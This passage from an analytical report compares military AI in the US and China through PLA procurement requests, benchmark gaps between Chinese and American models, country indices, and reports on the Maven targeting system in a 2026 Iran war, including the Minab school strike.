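Award notices often give little more than a title and a price. Requests for proposal contain more detail, because bidders need to know what to build. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They concentrated on requests related to command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most of those for robots, vehicles and chips to later studies.

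One unit wanted a system for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. The system would collect public video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and store them in a searchable library. A user could then replace a face in a video with one from the library, or generate a new scene with speech. Another request was for software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data.

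Another unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Such a system could pass a target's location from one drone's camera to another drone's missile, but its communications would have to withstand enemy jamming.

Many requests concerned American submarines. The PLA wanted AI that could recognise a vessel from sonar recordings, and a great deal of data about the sea, including its normal noise, temperature and saltiness. Temperature and salt affect how sound travels through water, so software that has data on the usual conditions has a better chance of detecting something unusual. The same measurements help fishing fleets and marine scientists, and Probasco and colleagues could not always tell which requests had a military purpose. They assumed that every request did, since the PLA was the buyer.

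The researchers had similar trouble telling which requests involved AI. In requests about satellites, "algorithm" might mean machine learning or ordinary orbit calculations, and the Chinese term for "target detection" can simply mean finding an object in an image. They usually included the doubtful cases. They also chose not to count requests by type, so the study cannot show whether the PLA cares more about submarines than about deepfakes.

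Most of the requests had small budgets, and many required delivery within three to six months of signing. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting widely and does not expect every project to succeed. That seems right, and the approach may be a sensible way to buy a technology that changes so quickly. However, the requests show only when delivery was due. ChatGPT reached GenAI.mil weeks late, and the PLA's suppliers presumably miss deadlines too. Many of the requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest AI companies.

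### DeepSeek models and American chips

More recent requests name particular AI models and chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) reports that PLA units have sought systems based on models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, summarise, compare images and analyse flight paths. Another requested a DeepSeek system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack".

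The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* provides some confirmation from outside CSET. It describes dozens of documents, published on a PLA procurement platform over about six months in 2025, that specify tools based on DeepSeek's models. It also reports that several defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA.

McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial companies, not the Chinese government, build China's most capable models. If so, the PLA gets its general-purpose AI much as DoD does. But the PLA has an advantage because DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so a unit can run a copy without having to negotiate over how it will be used, as DoD had to with Anthropic.

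The researchers also found hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US restrictions on exports to China. It wanted to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. In 2024 another unit sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer and required the supplier to offer Nvidia chips as well.

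These are small amounts of computing. Sixteen H100s are enough to run an existing model or adapt a small one, but at the training speed assumed earlier, they would take about 500 years to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run. Narwhal, the US Navy supercomputer, can provide ten million core-hours in about a day and a half. None of the requests described comes close to the computers needed to build a frontier model, although the PLA would be unlikely to advertise for those.

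McFaul and Bresnick use the requests to argue for tighter export controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA does not need American chips and could not rely on them. The requests show that some PLA units want the chips anyway, but not how many units received them or whether Chinese chips would have been adequate. Many of the PLA's requests specify domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "deploying" these models, which requests alone do not show, though they acknowledge that they cannot judge the scale of use.

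### What Chinese military writers worry about

Chinese defence specialists are often less confident about China's progress in military AI than American commentators are. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) draws on 130 Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare from 2020 to 2022, and concentrates on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers of those 59 included PLA researchers, engineers at arms companies and university academics, and most of them thought the United States was ahead in military AI. One article, from a laboratory at Tsinghua University, described China's effort as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thought might be an exaggeration.

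Poor data was a major worry. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data, and exercises are a poor substitute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* reports similar complaints in the PLA's own media. These complaints give some independent support to Hegseth's claim that DoD's two decades of operational data are an advantage, though data from Iraq and Afghanistan may not help much in a naval war over Taiwan.

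The writers also doubted that the PLA's networks could carry enough data. Some wrote that sensor data often could not leave the aircraft or vehicle that collected it in time to be useful, and that jamming could cut drones off from their operators. Given these doubts, the PLA may have requested a system to control 80 aircraft either because its networks were improving or because they were not good enough.

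Others criticised China's sensors, its lack of common technical standards and its methods for testing AI. DoD has several of the same problems and has halved the office that oversees its operational tests.

The study does not cover what the articles said about personnel, but Bresnick and his colleagues discuss the PLA's officers elsewhere. Probasco and colleagues write that China's leaders do not fully trust their officers' judgement, which makes decision support systems especially attractive to the PLA. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises a later article in which the same researchers warn that the PLA may be tempted to let AI replace inexperienced officers instead of helping them. A commander who cannot judge a plan will also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. Bresnick has separately questioned whether the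 PLA has enough technically skilled people, and whether it can take full advantage of such systems while making its decisions centrally.

The Chinese specialists who raised these doubts were writing mainly for each other, so they had little reason to mislead foreigners. But many had no access to secret programmes, and censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. Some also had a reason to stress weaknesses. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association, for instance, complained about Chinese sensors and called for government money to improve them. Bresnick also selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so their worried tone is to be expected.

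The articles predate DeepSeek's models, so their complaints about the AI software of 2022 are out of date. China still lacks combat experience, and new models alone do not fix a bad radio link.

American officials have often worried that China is ahead. The Chinese articles are useful because they reveal some of the PLA's faults, much as GAO's reports do for DoD.

### From a request to a working system

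A request shows that somebody in the PLA wanted a system and had permission to look for a supplier, and an award shows that the PLA chose a supplier. Neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the system worked or that soldiers used it.

Requests are also hard to trace through to awards. CSET found more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 but only 2,857 award notices from the same two years. One project may have produced several requests, the PLA does not publish every award, and some projects were still under way, so the gap does not show that two-thirds of the requests failed.

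The technical figures in a request need the same caution. One PLA buyer asked for cameras that could identify people from a photograph of the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy, but this was a specification rather than a test result. A request can also be evidence of weakness, since armed forces ask for things they lack. The many requests for better submarine detection are consistent with Chinese writers' complaints about China's underwater sensors.

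An award is stronger evidence, but the winner may not be the most capable bidder. Gregory Allen of CSIS has argued that much of the Chinese government's AI money goes to companies with better political connections than technical skills, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

CSET's collection is weak evidence about the PLA's best military research because it contains no secret documents, and Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons. If the PLA were developing an AI-controlled fighter or a new command system for its nuclear forces, the collection's notices would probably not reveal it.

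Outsiders also have trouble checking the latest findings. CSET put the contract data from its first study online, but the requests in its 2026 study have disappeared from the internet. Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, though they invite readers to contact them with questions. The Jamestown Foundation's separate search makes it unlikely that CSET has badly misread the PLA's interest in DeepSeek, but readers largely have to trust the researchers' account of the deepfake library and the 80 aircraft.

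CSET's *Letter from the Director* (2026) describes the centre's work as using contracts to assess what China will do before it does it. Procurement notices can show what the PLA is going to attempt, but not which attempts will succeed. *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, adds other evidence by comparing drone purchases with training exercises and Chinese journal articles. If a drone appears in an exercise after the PLA has asked for it, the PLA has received at least one.

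### Reading US contracts the same way

A Chinese analyst using the same method could make DoD look formidable, because DoD also publishes requests for experimental AI. Probasco and colleagues cite a US Navy notice from April 2025 for a "Virtual Agent for Data Fusion and Understanding", which would fit easily into their collection of Chinese records.

The analyst would find the plans for the XM-30's targeting software and Replicator's drones, but might miss that the Army refused to pay for the software and that Replicator fell far short of its target. The PLA has presumably had similar disappointments that nobody has made public.

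Contract values can be just as misleading. TIME reported a Brookings Institution study that found the potential value of US government AI contracts rose from $355 million to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023. DoD accounted for almost all of the increase. But potential value is what the contracts would be worth if the government extended each one as far as it could. The amount DoD had committed rose from $190 million to $557 million. An analyst could therefore report that American military AI had grown thirteenfold or threefold, depending on which figure they used.

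Comparing document counts would be even more misleading, because CSET's 9,000 requests show what the PLA asked for, whereas DoD's 378 reported uses of AI show what DoD does. The comparison would make the PLA look 24 times as active.

The method can also miss successful systems. DoD's 2025 agreements with four AI companies would appear in a list of contracts as four entries, which would not show how many people later tried GenAI.mil. If a Chinese company's model became equally popular in the PLA, its contract might look no more important than thousands of others.

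## Model test scores, country indices and expert estimates

Procurement notices show what the PLA wants to do with Chinese AI models. Outsiders can judge how good those models are from test scores, which they can often check because anyone can download many of the models. Test scores are the most direct public evidence of who builds the best models, but they are a poor guide to which armed forces benefit more from AI. The country rankings and official warnings that often appear alongside them are poor guides to this too.

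### Gaps in months

To work out a gap in months, analysts take the score of the follower's best model, find when the leader first matched or beat it, and count the time since. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so Kimi was 93 days, or about three months, behind the best closed models on sale. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

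Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and released the model's weights on 4 November. The gap is 52 days if the count stops at the first date and 64 days if it stops at the second.

The comparison also depends on the tests used. On a second Artificial Analysis index, Kimi scored 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53. Raschka did not use that index because its tests change from one version to the next. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with the same problem by dividing recent history into eras and comparing models on tests from each era.

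A gap in months doesn't show how much better the leader is. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Kimi K3* that it was fewer months behind than its predecessors, but that "the months are denser now". If progress doubles in speed, the difference in ability grows even if the gap stays at three months.

Percentage gaps between model ratings are a worse measure because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a Stanford University report in which the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena asks people to pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote which, and converts their votes into ratings. If the leader's rating is 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, and by the usual formula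 voters should prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any of the predictions. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3% in October, which makes the two countries sound almost level.

### Government tests of Chinese models

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing centre in the Department of Commerce, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had examined. CAISI (2026) put the model about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind.

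The difference came mostly from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public tests of advanced high-school mathematics, V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, similarly found open models 8–10 months behind on private tests and 4–6 months behind on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably the better guide.

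CAISI chose its tests in advance, so it did not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It combined them with a method from school examinations, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI then converts ability into points, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of success by 10. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI weighted cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, but the gap would almost disappear on mathematics alone.

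The next leading Chinese model did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability lay between those of the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

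Of the skills tested, cybersecurity has the clearest military use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put a newer model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. Epoch used different tests, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened.

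| Chinese model | Tests | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | About 4 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months | CAISI |

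Estimates for a single model can vary widely, as they did for Kimi K3. It went on sale in mid-July, and within a day Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had shaken policymakers who had been reassured by a lead of six to 12 months. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who talked of a gap of "weeks". Raschka calculates that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Mowshowitz put it at least four months behind and guessed six.

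A week after Kimi K3's launch, the British and American institutes published a joint test of its hacking skills. They had the model attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, the best models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

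But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, so for someone without special access the practical gap in hacking is smaller than the gap in scores. A model six months behind can still do a lot of damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

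### From civilian models to military ones

Elbaum argues that DoD will keep a strategic advantage as long as American companies lead, because its most advanced systems depend on their models. He adds that DoD must also integrate and test the models well. Delays in adoption can easily outweigh the lead. If a PLA unit had installed Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot released the weights, it would have had a model as good as one that American civilians had been using for 64 days. DoD added ChatGPT to GenAI.mil almost nine months after opening it. If DoD took that long to install a new American model, the PLA unit would have the better model for most of that time.

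No public source shows that any PLA unit works that fast. Nor would a better chatbot fix the PLA's problems with communications and sensors.

The American lead is also hard to protect because a rival can learn from a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". This requires only the teacher's answers, so it works even on a closed model. Distillation replaces some expensive research with cheaper imitation, and export controls on chips do less to prevent it.

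Elbaum's example of distillation is a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. Llama was the student in that experiment, not the teacher as he describes it, and an OpenAI model supplied the answers it was trained on. The $600 therefore came on top of the cost of training Llama, which makes the saving much less dramatic, though still large.

A distilled model may also do better on tests than in real work. Mowshowitz thought this was probably true of Kimi K3, which he called "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the model's weak hacking results. If so, general test scores understate the gap in some skills that matter to armed forces. Distillation also works better for catching up than for getting ahead, because it requires another model that can already produce the answers.

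Chips affect how many people can use a model as well as how good it is. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own computers. The PLA could do this too, but it would need enough chips to serve its users, and we cannot tell from a test score whether it has them. The quality gap may also grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

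These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use or that companies let them test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic has disclosed three models better than anything it sells. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. Elbaum proposes that DoD place staff inside American AI companies to spot important advances, then arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release. This would increase DoD's lead over the PLA without changing the published gap.

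### Country indices

Some organisations try to measure a country's overall strength in AI with a composite index. They collect figures on things like research papers, investment, skilled workers and computers, convert them to a common scale, and take a weighted sum. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool gave the United States 79 points for 2024, China 37 and India 22. The British news company Tortoise Media also ranked the United States first and China second in its September 2024 Global AI Index, but it ranked Singapore third. Singapore's population is less than 1% of India's, so the two indices probably treat country size differently.

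The weights in a country index can decide which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 90 for its models and 40 for adoption, and country B scores 80 and 60. With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 65. If models count for 80% of the total and adoption for 20%, A leads by 80 to 76.

| Weight on models and adoption | Country A | Country B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | 80 | 76 | A |
| 50:50 | 65 | 70 | B |

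A leads if models count for more than two-thirds of the total, and B leads if they count for less. The right weight depends on what the index is for, so no experiment can establish it. A software company choosing where to open an office and a general planning for a war over Taiwan should use different weights. Stanford lets users set their own, so they can easily check whether a reasonable change in the weights alters a ranking.

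The United States leads China by so much in the Stanford index that small changes would not reverse the order. This is reasonable evidence of a broad national lead in 2024, though much has changed since. The index has no category for military AI, so it is hardly evidence about armed forces. Even an index that combined all the relevant measures would lose the detail a commander needs, because it would average them. For example, a country with excellent models but no working radio links would get a middling score, although its AI might be useless in battle.

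### Net assessment

Net assessment is a better method for comparing armed forces. It compares two militaries in a particular kind of conflict. Analysts look at each side's weapons, training, supplies and plans, how these have changed over time, and how each side might exploit the other's weaknesses. They also consider how the rival's leaders see the military balance, since those leaders will act on that view.

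To assess AI in a war over Taiwan, the analysts might ask how quickly American forces could find Chinese ships, how well the PLA could hide them or jam the sensors, and whether either side would have enough missiles to act on the information. Faster targeting software would help the United States little if it ran out of missiles in the first week. A single score for each country would not show these factors, or how the answers could change between the first day of the war and the third month.

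DoD had an Office of Net Assessment from 1973, and Andrew Marshall ran it until 2015. He was well known for doubting other agencies' figures, including the CIA's estimates of the burden of defence spending on the Soviet economy. Most of the office's own assessments were secret. Critics, including Senator Charles Grassley, questioned whether the studies the office bought from contractors were worth the money.

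In March 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to close and moved its staff to other jobs. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it in line with the department's priorities. The closure removed little from the public record, because outsiders had rarely seen the office's work. DoD could lose more, because the office's main job was to compare the two sides, and test scores and procurement notices cover only one side at a time.

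### What officials and experts claim

The US intelligence agencies still publish a brief judgement every year. ODNI (2026) prepared the latest annual threat assessment with all of the agencies and the wider government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, presented it to the Senate on 18 March. In her opening statement, she called China "the most capable competitor" in AI (Gabbard, 2026). That implies the United States leads, but she did not say by how much or distinguish between models and military use.

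The written assessment adds that China is "driving AI adoption at scale", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It attributes this to the country's skilled workers, large datasets, government funding and foreign partnerships. The previous year's edition described a Chinese strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. China's goal and efforts could each lead to a wide range of results.

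DoD's December 2025 annual report on China's military found that Chinese companies and universities had narrowed the gap with the leading American language models during 2024. Although the report is about the military, it used civilian models as a measure of progress.

Some outside experts go further. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who responded to Kimi K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He had good reason to doubt the old estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap in general models, though the later hacking tests give reason to doubt that China had caught up in everything.

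Statements about who leads also tend to grow more alarming as others repeat them. In August Emil Michael, DoD's research and engineering chief, warned at an event in Washington that failing to lead in AI would endanger American military and economic superiority. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, reported this under a headline that said China could overtake the United States. In the remark it quotes, Michael describes what would follow if America did not lead, but doesn't estimate how likely that is. American reporters can also exaggerate in this way. Defense One reported that Gabbard described a "China-run" operation that used AI to extort money from hospitals and governments, but in her statement as delivered she mentioned only "cyber actors".

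Michael can see secret intelligence and his own department's test results, so his opinion is worth more than most. But he also oversees DoD's research and wants the department to adopt AI faster. A warning helps him whether the United States is far ahead or slightly behind, so his warning is weak evidence for either. During the missile gap, the Air Force had a similar interest in a large Soviet threat, and it gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

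The intelligence agencies don't sell AI products, but politics may influence what they emphasise. Defense One noted that the 2026 assessment left out AI's role in disinformation and election interference, which officials had discussed at length two years earlier. In the meantime, the administration had dismantled programmes to counter disinformation. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) argues that the document underestimates cyber threats and China's plans for Taiwan. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects the assessment to put pressure on the government to reconsider its cuts to research spending.

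American AI companies have reason to tell Congress that Chinese models are dangerous and to tell customers that they are second-rate. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, told Axios that American companies would hardly lobby against open-weight models unless they saw them as serious competition (*China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). Mozilla has its own interests, as it has long promoted open software.

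CAISI is part of the US government, which restricts chip exports to China, and evidence that Chinese models are behind makes that policy look successful. Its findings still deserve more weight than the speeches because it explains its method, and anyone with enough computing power can download the same Chinese models and repeat the public tests. The British institute, which has less at stake in American export policy, also found Chinese models several months behind in hacking.

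No comparable check exists for claims about secret systems or about how well either military uses AI. The most credible statements on those subjects are those that reflect badly on the speaker's own side. Michael, for example, admitted that his department had relied on a single model for classified work, and Chinese specialists complained about the PLA's data.

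## Use in war and in exercises

Armed forces have used AI in several recent wars, and of the public evidence, reports of that use come closest to showing its military effect. The most detailed reports are about the Maven Smart System, which US forces tried out in exercises for years before the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026.

### How Maven proposes a target

Maven shows its users a live map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Maven can draw on drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written reports. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a possible target, such as a vehicle. A person then confirms or rejects the label. If the user makes the object a target, Maven lists the aircraft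 and other weapons that could strike it, ranked by distance, fuel and arrival time. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

Much of the time saved comes from combining data, which does not require advanced AI. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Taken literally, software that did all the collecting would let them do about 33 times as much analysis, even if it used no AI. A rival with weaker models but well-connected databases could get much of the same benefit.

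Language models let users question the system in plain English and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Much of what is publicly known comes from Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models had made it five times as fast again. Together that would be a 50-fold gain, but CSIS gives no measurements to support either figure.

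Accuracy figures are scarcer and less favourable. *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF), gives Maven's accuracy in identifying objects as about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. Bloomberg reported the same figures in 2024 for recognising tanks, so current models may do better. Even at 60%, the software could be useful. If analysts have time to search only a tenth of the images, they will find about 8% of the tanks, while Maven can search all the images and find 60%. But Maven will also raise false alarms, and the accuracy figure does not show how many.

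A correct detection can still lead to a bad strike, because detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm labourer called Barakat, said that two friends had been driving him home. Both died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

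### What the exercises measured

The most quoted evidence for Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* found that a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

This is a hundredfold reduction in staff, but the comparison is between an exercise and a war. The Iraq cell covered a wide area and many targets, under real pressure. Networks, digital maps and sensors also improved over the twenty years between the two, so AI doesn't account for the whole difference. The comparison is still good evidence that a small team can now do work that once needed a very large one.

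Another figure from the study, 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, was the "ultimate goal" in the original wording, which C4ISRNET quotes. People often repeat the figure as if the corps had achieved it. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

The Air Force came closer to a fair test in 2025 with a series of experiments called DASH, in which people and software planned responses to the same simulated problems. It reported that 97% of the plans from the best program were workable, compared with 48% of those made by people. This comparison favours the software because it measures the best program against typical human performance.

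### Maven in the Iran war

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the pace as more than double that of the opening of the 2003 Iraq war. The first comparison implies a limit of about 100 targets a day before Maven, but the second allows for several hundred a day in 2003, so they can't both be right unless they count different things.

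Neither comparison isolates Maven's contribution, because the number of targets a force can hit also depends on its aircraft, missiles and bases, and on how many targets it has prepared in advance. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Central Command keeps a list of fixed sites compiled over decades, and AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. The first day may therefore be better evidence of how many weapons the United States had in range than of how good its AI was.

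After that, the campaign slowed. It averaged about 340 targets a day overall, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after three weeks. Kane and Chaudhry report a claim in Manson's book that Maven has made 5,000 a day possible. If so, US forces were using a tenth of that capacity or less, and something other than Maven was probably limiting the pace.

One candidate is ammunition. Cameron Stanley, who runs CDAO, said in September that the war had shown the need for a better way to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Another is a shortage of targets worth attacking, since a model can detect many more objects than a commander has reason to attack. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted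 (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026).

Officials also give different figures for how much time Maven saves. RTÉ quotes Cooper as saying AI tools can cut hours or days of work to seconds. Stanley (2026) gave Congress two figures within two pages of *Written Statement for the Record*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports a smaller saving, taken from a Bloomberg investigation.

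| Source | Before | With AI | What got faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper, in RTÉ | Hours, sometimes days | Seconds | Unspecified "processes" |
| Stanley | Days | Seconds | "Targeting timelines" |
| Stanley | Weeks | Hours | Synchronising targeting across Central Command's region |
| Bloomberg, in EconoTimes | Hours | Minutes | Work on lists of proposed targets |

Each of these may be true of a different step. "Seconds" probably refers to a search through data, because a person needs longer than that to review a target properly.

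There is much better evidence that troops used Maven heavily. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that use on classified networks rose by 89% in one month. Daily use of language models rose 45-fold to a peak of about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that such models read and write. Stanley counted just over 50,000 users, so the peak comes to as much as 400,000 tokens each. That is more than Breaking Defense's figure for a heavy civilian user, which suggests that automated agents were reading a lot of documents. When Breaking Defense asked what this use had produced in the war, DoD declined to give specific examples.

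Sources disagree about what Anthropic's Claude did within Maven. Hvylya, citing *The Washington Post*, reports that Maven with Claude suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Air Force Times adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for strikes. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude was used extensively but did not draw up target lists. These accounts are compatible if Claude sorted and described targets supplied by other software or by people. Anthropic was then in its dispute with DoD and had a reason to play down Claude's part in the killing.

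Stanley told Congress that the war had settled whether such systems work, and that the remaining question was how to get them to three million users. Yet by late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. Defense One (2026) had similarly argued in March that nothing linked the targets to the aims of the war.

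This shows that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of military effect, even though officials cite it more than any other. Maven may still have worked well, because a targeting system can work well in a badly planned campaign.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. DoD has not published its investigation, so the public account depends on leaks.

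The building had once belonged to the military base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the note was in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

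Maven's contribution is less clear. Bloomberg's sources said that the site was among those Maven recommended for attack, and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. China's state broadcaster CCTV, summarising American reports, adds that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account that the targeting software did contain warnings to check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them to save time.

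Semafor's sources blame people, not AI, because the base was probably on a target list that existed long before the war. They seem right about where the error began, but if Bloomberg is also right, Maven passed the error on faster, to people who thought the software had checked it. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, and linked this to staff cuts.

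US forces made comparable mistakes before Maven was in wide use, such as the 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people (Crootof, 2026, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). So Minab alone cannot show whether AI makes such errors more or less common. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

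### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and Sweden

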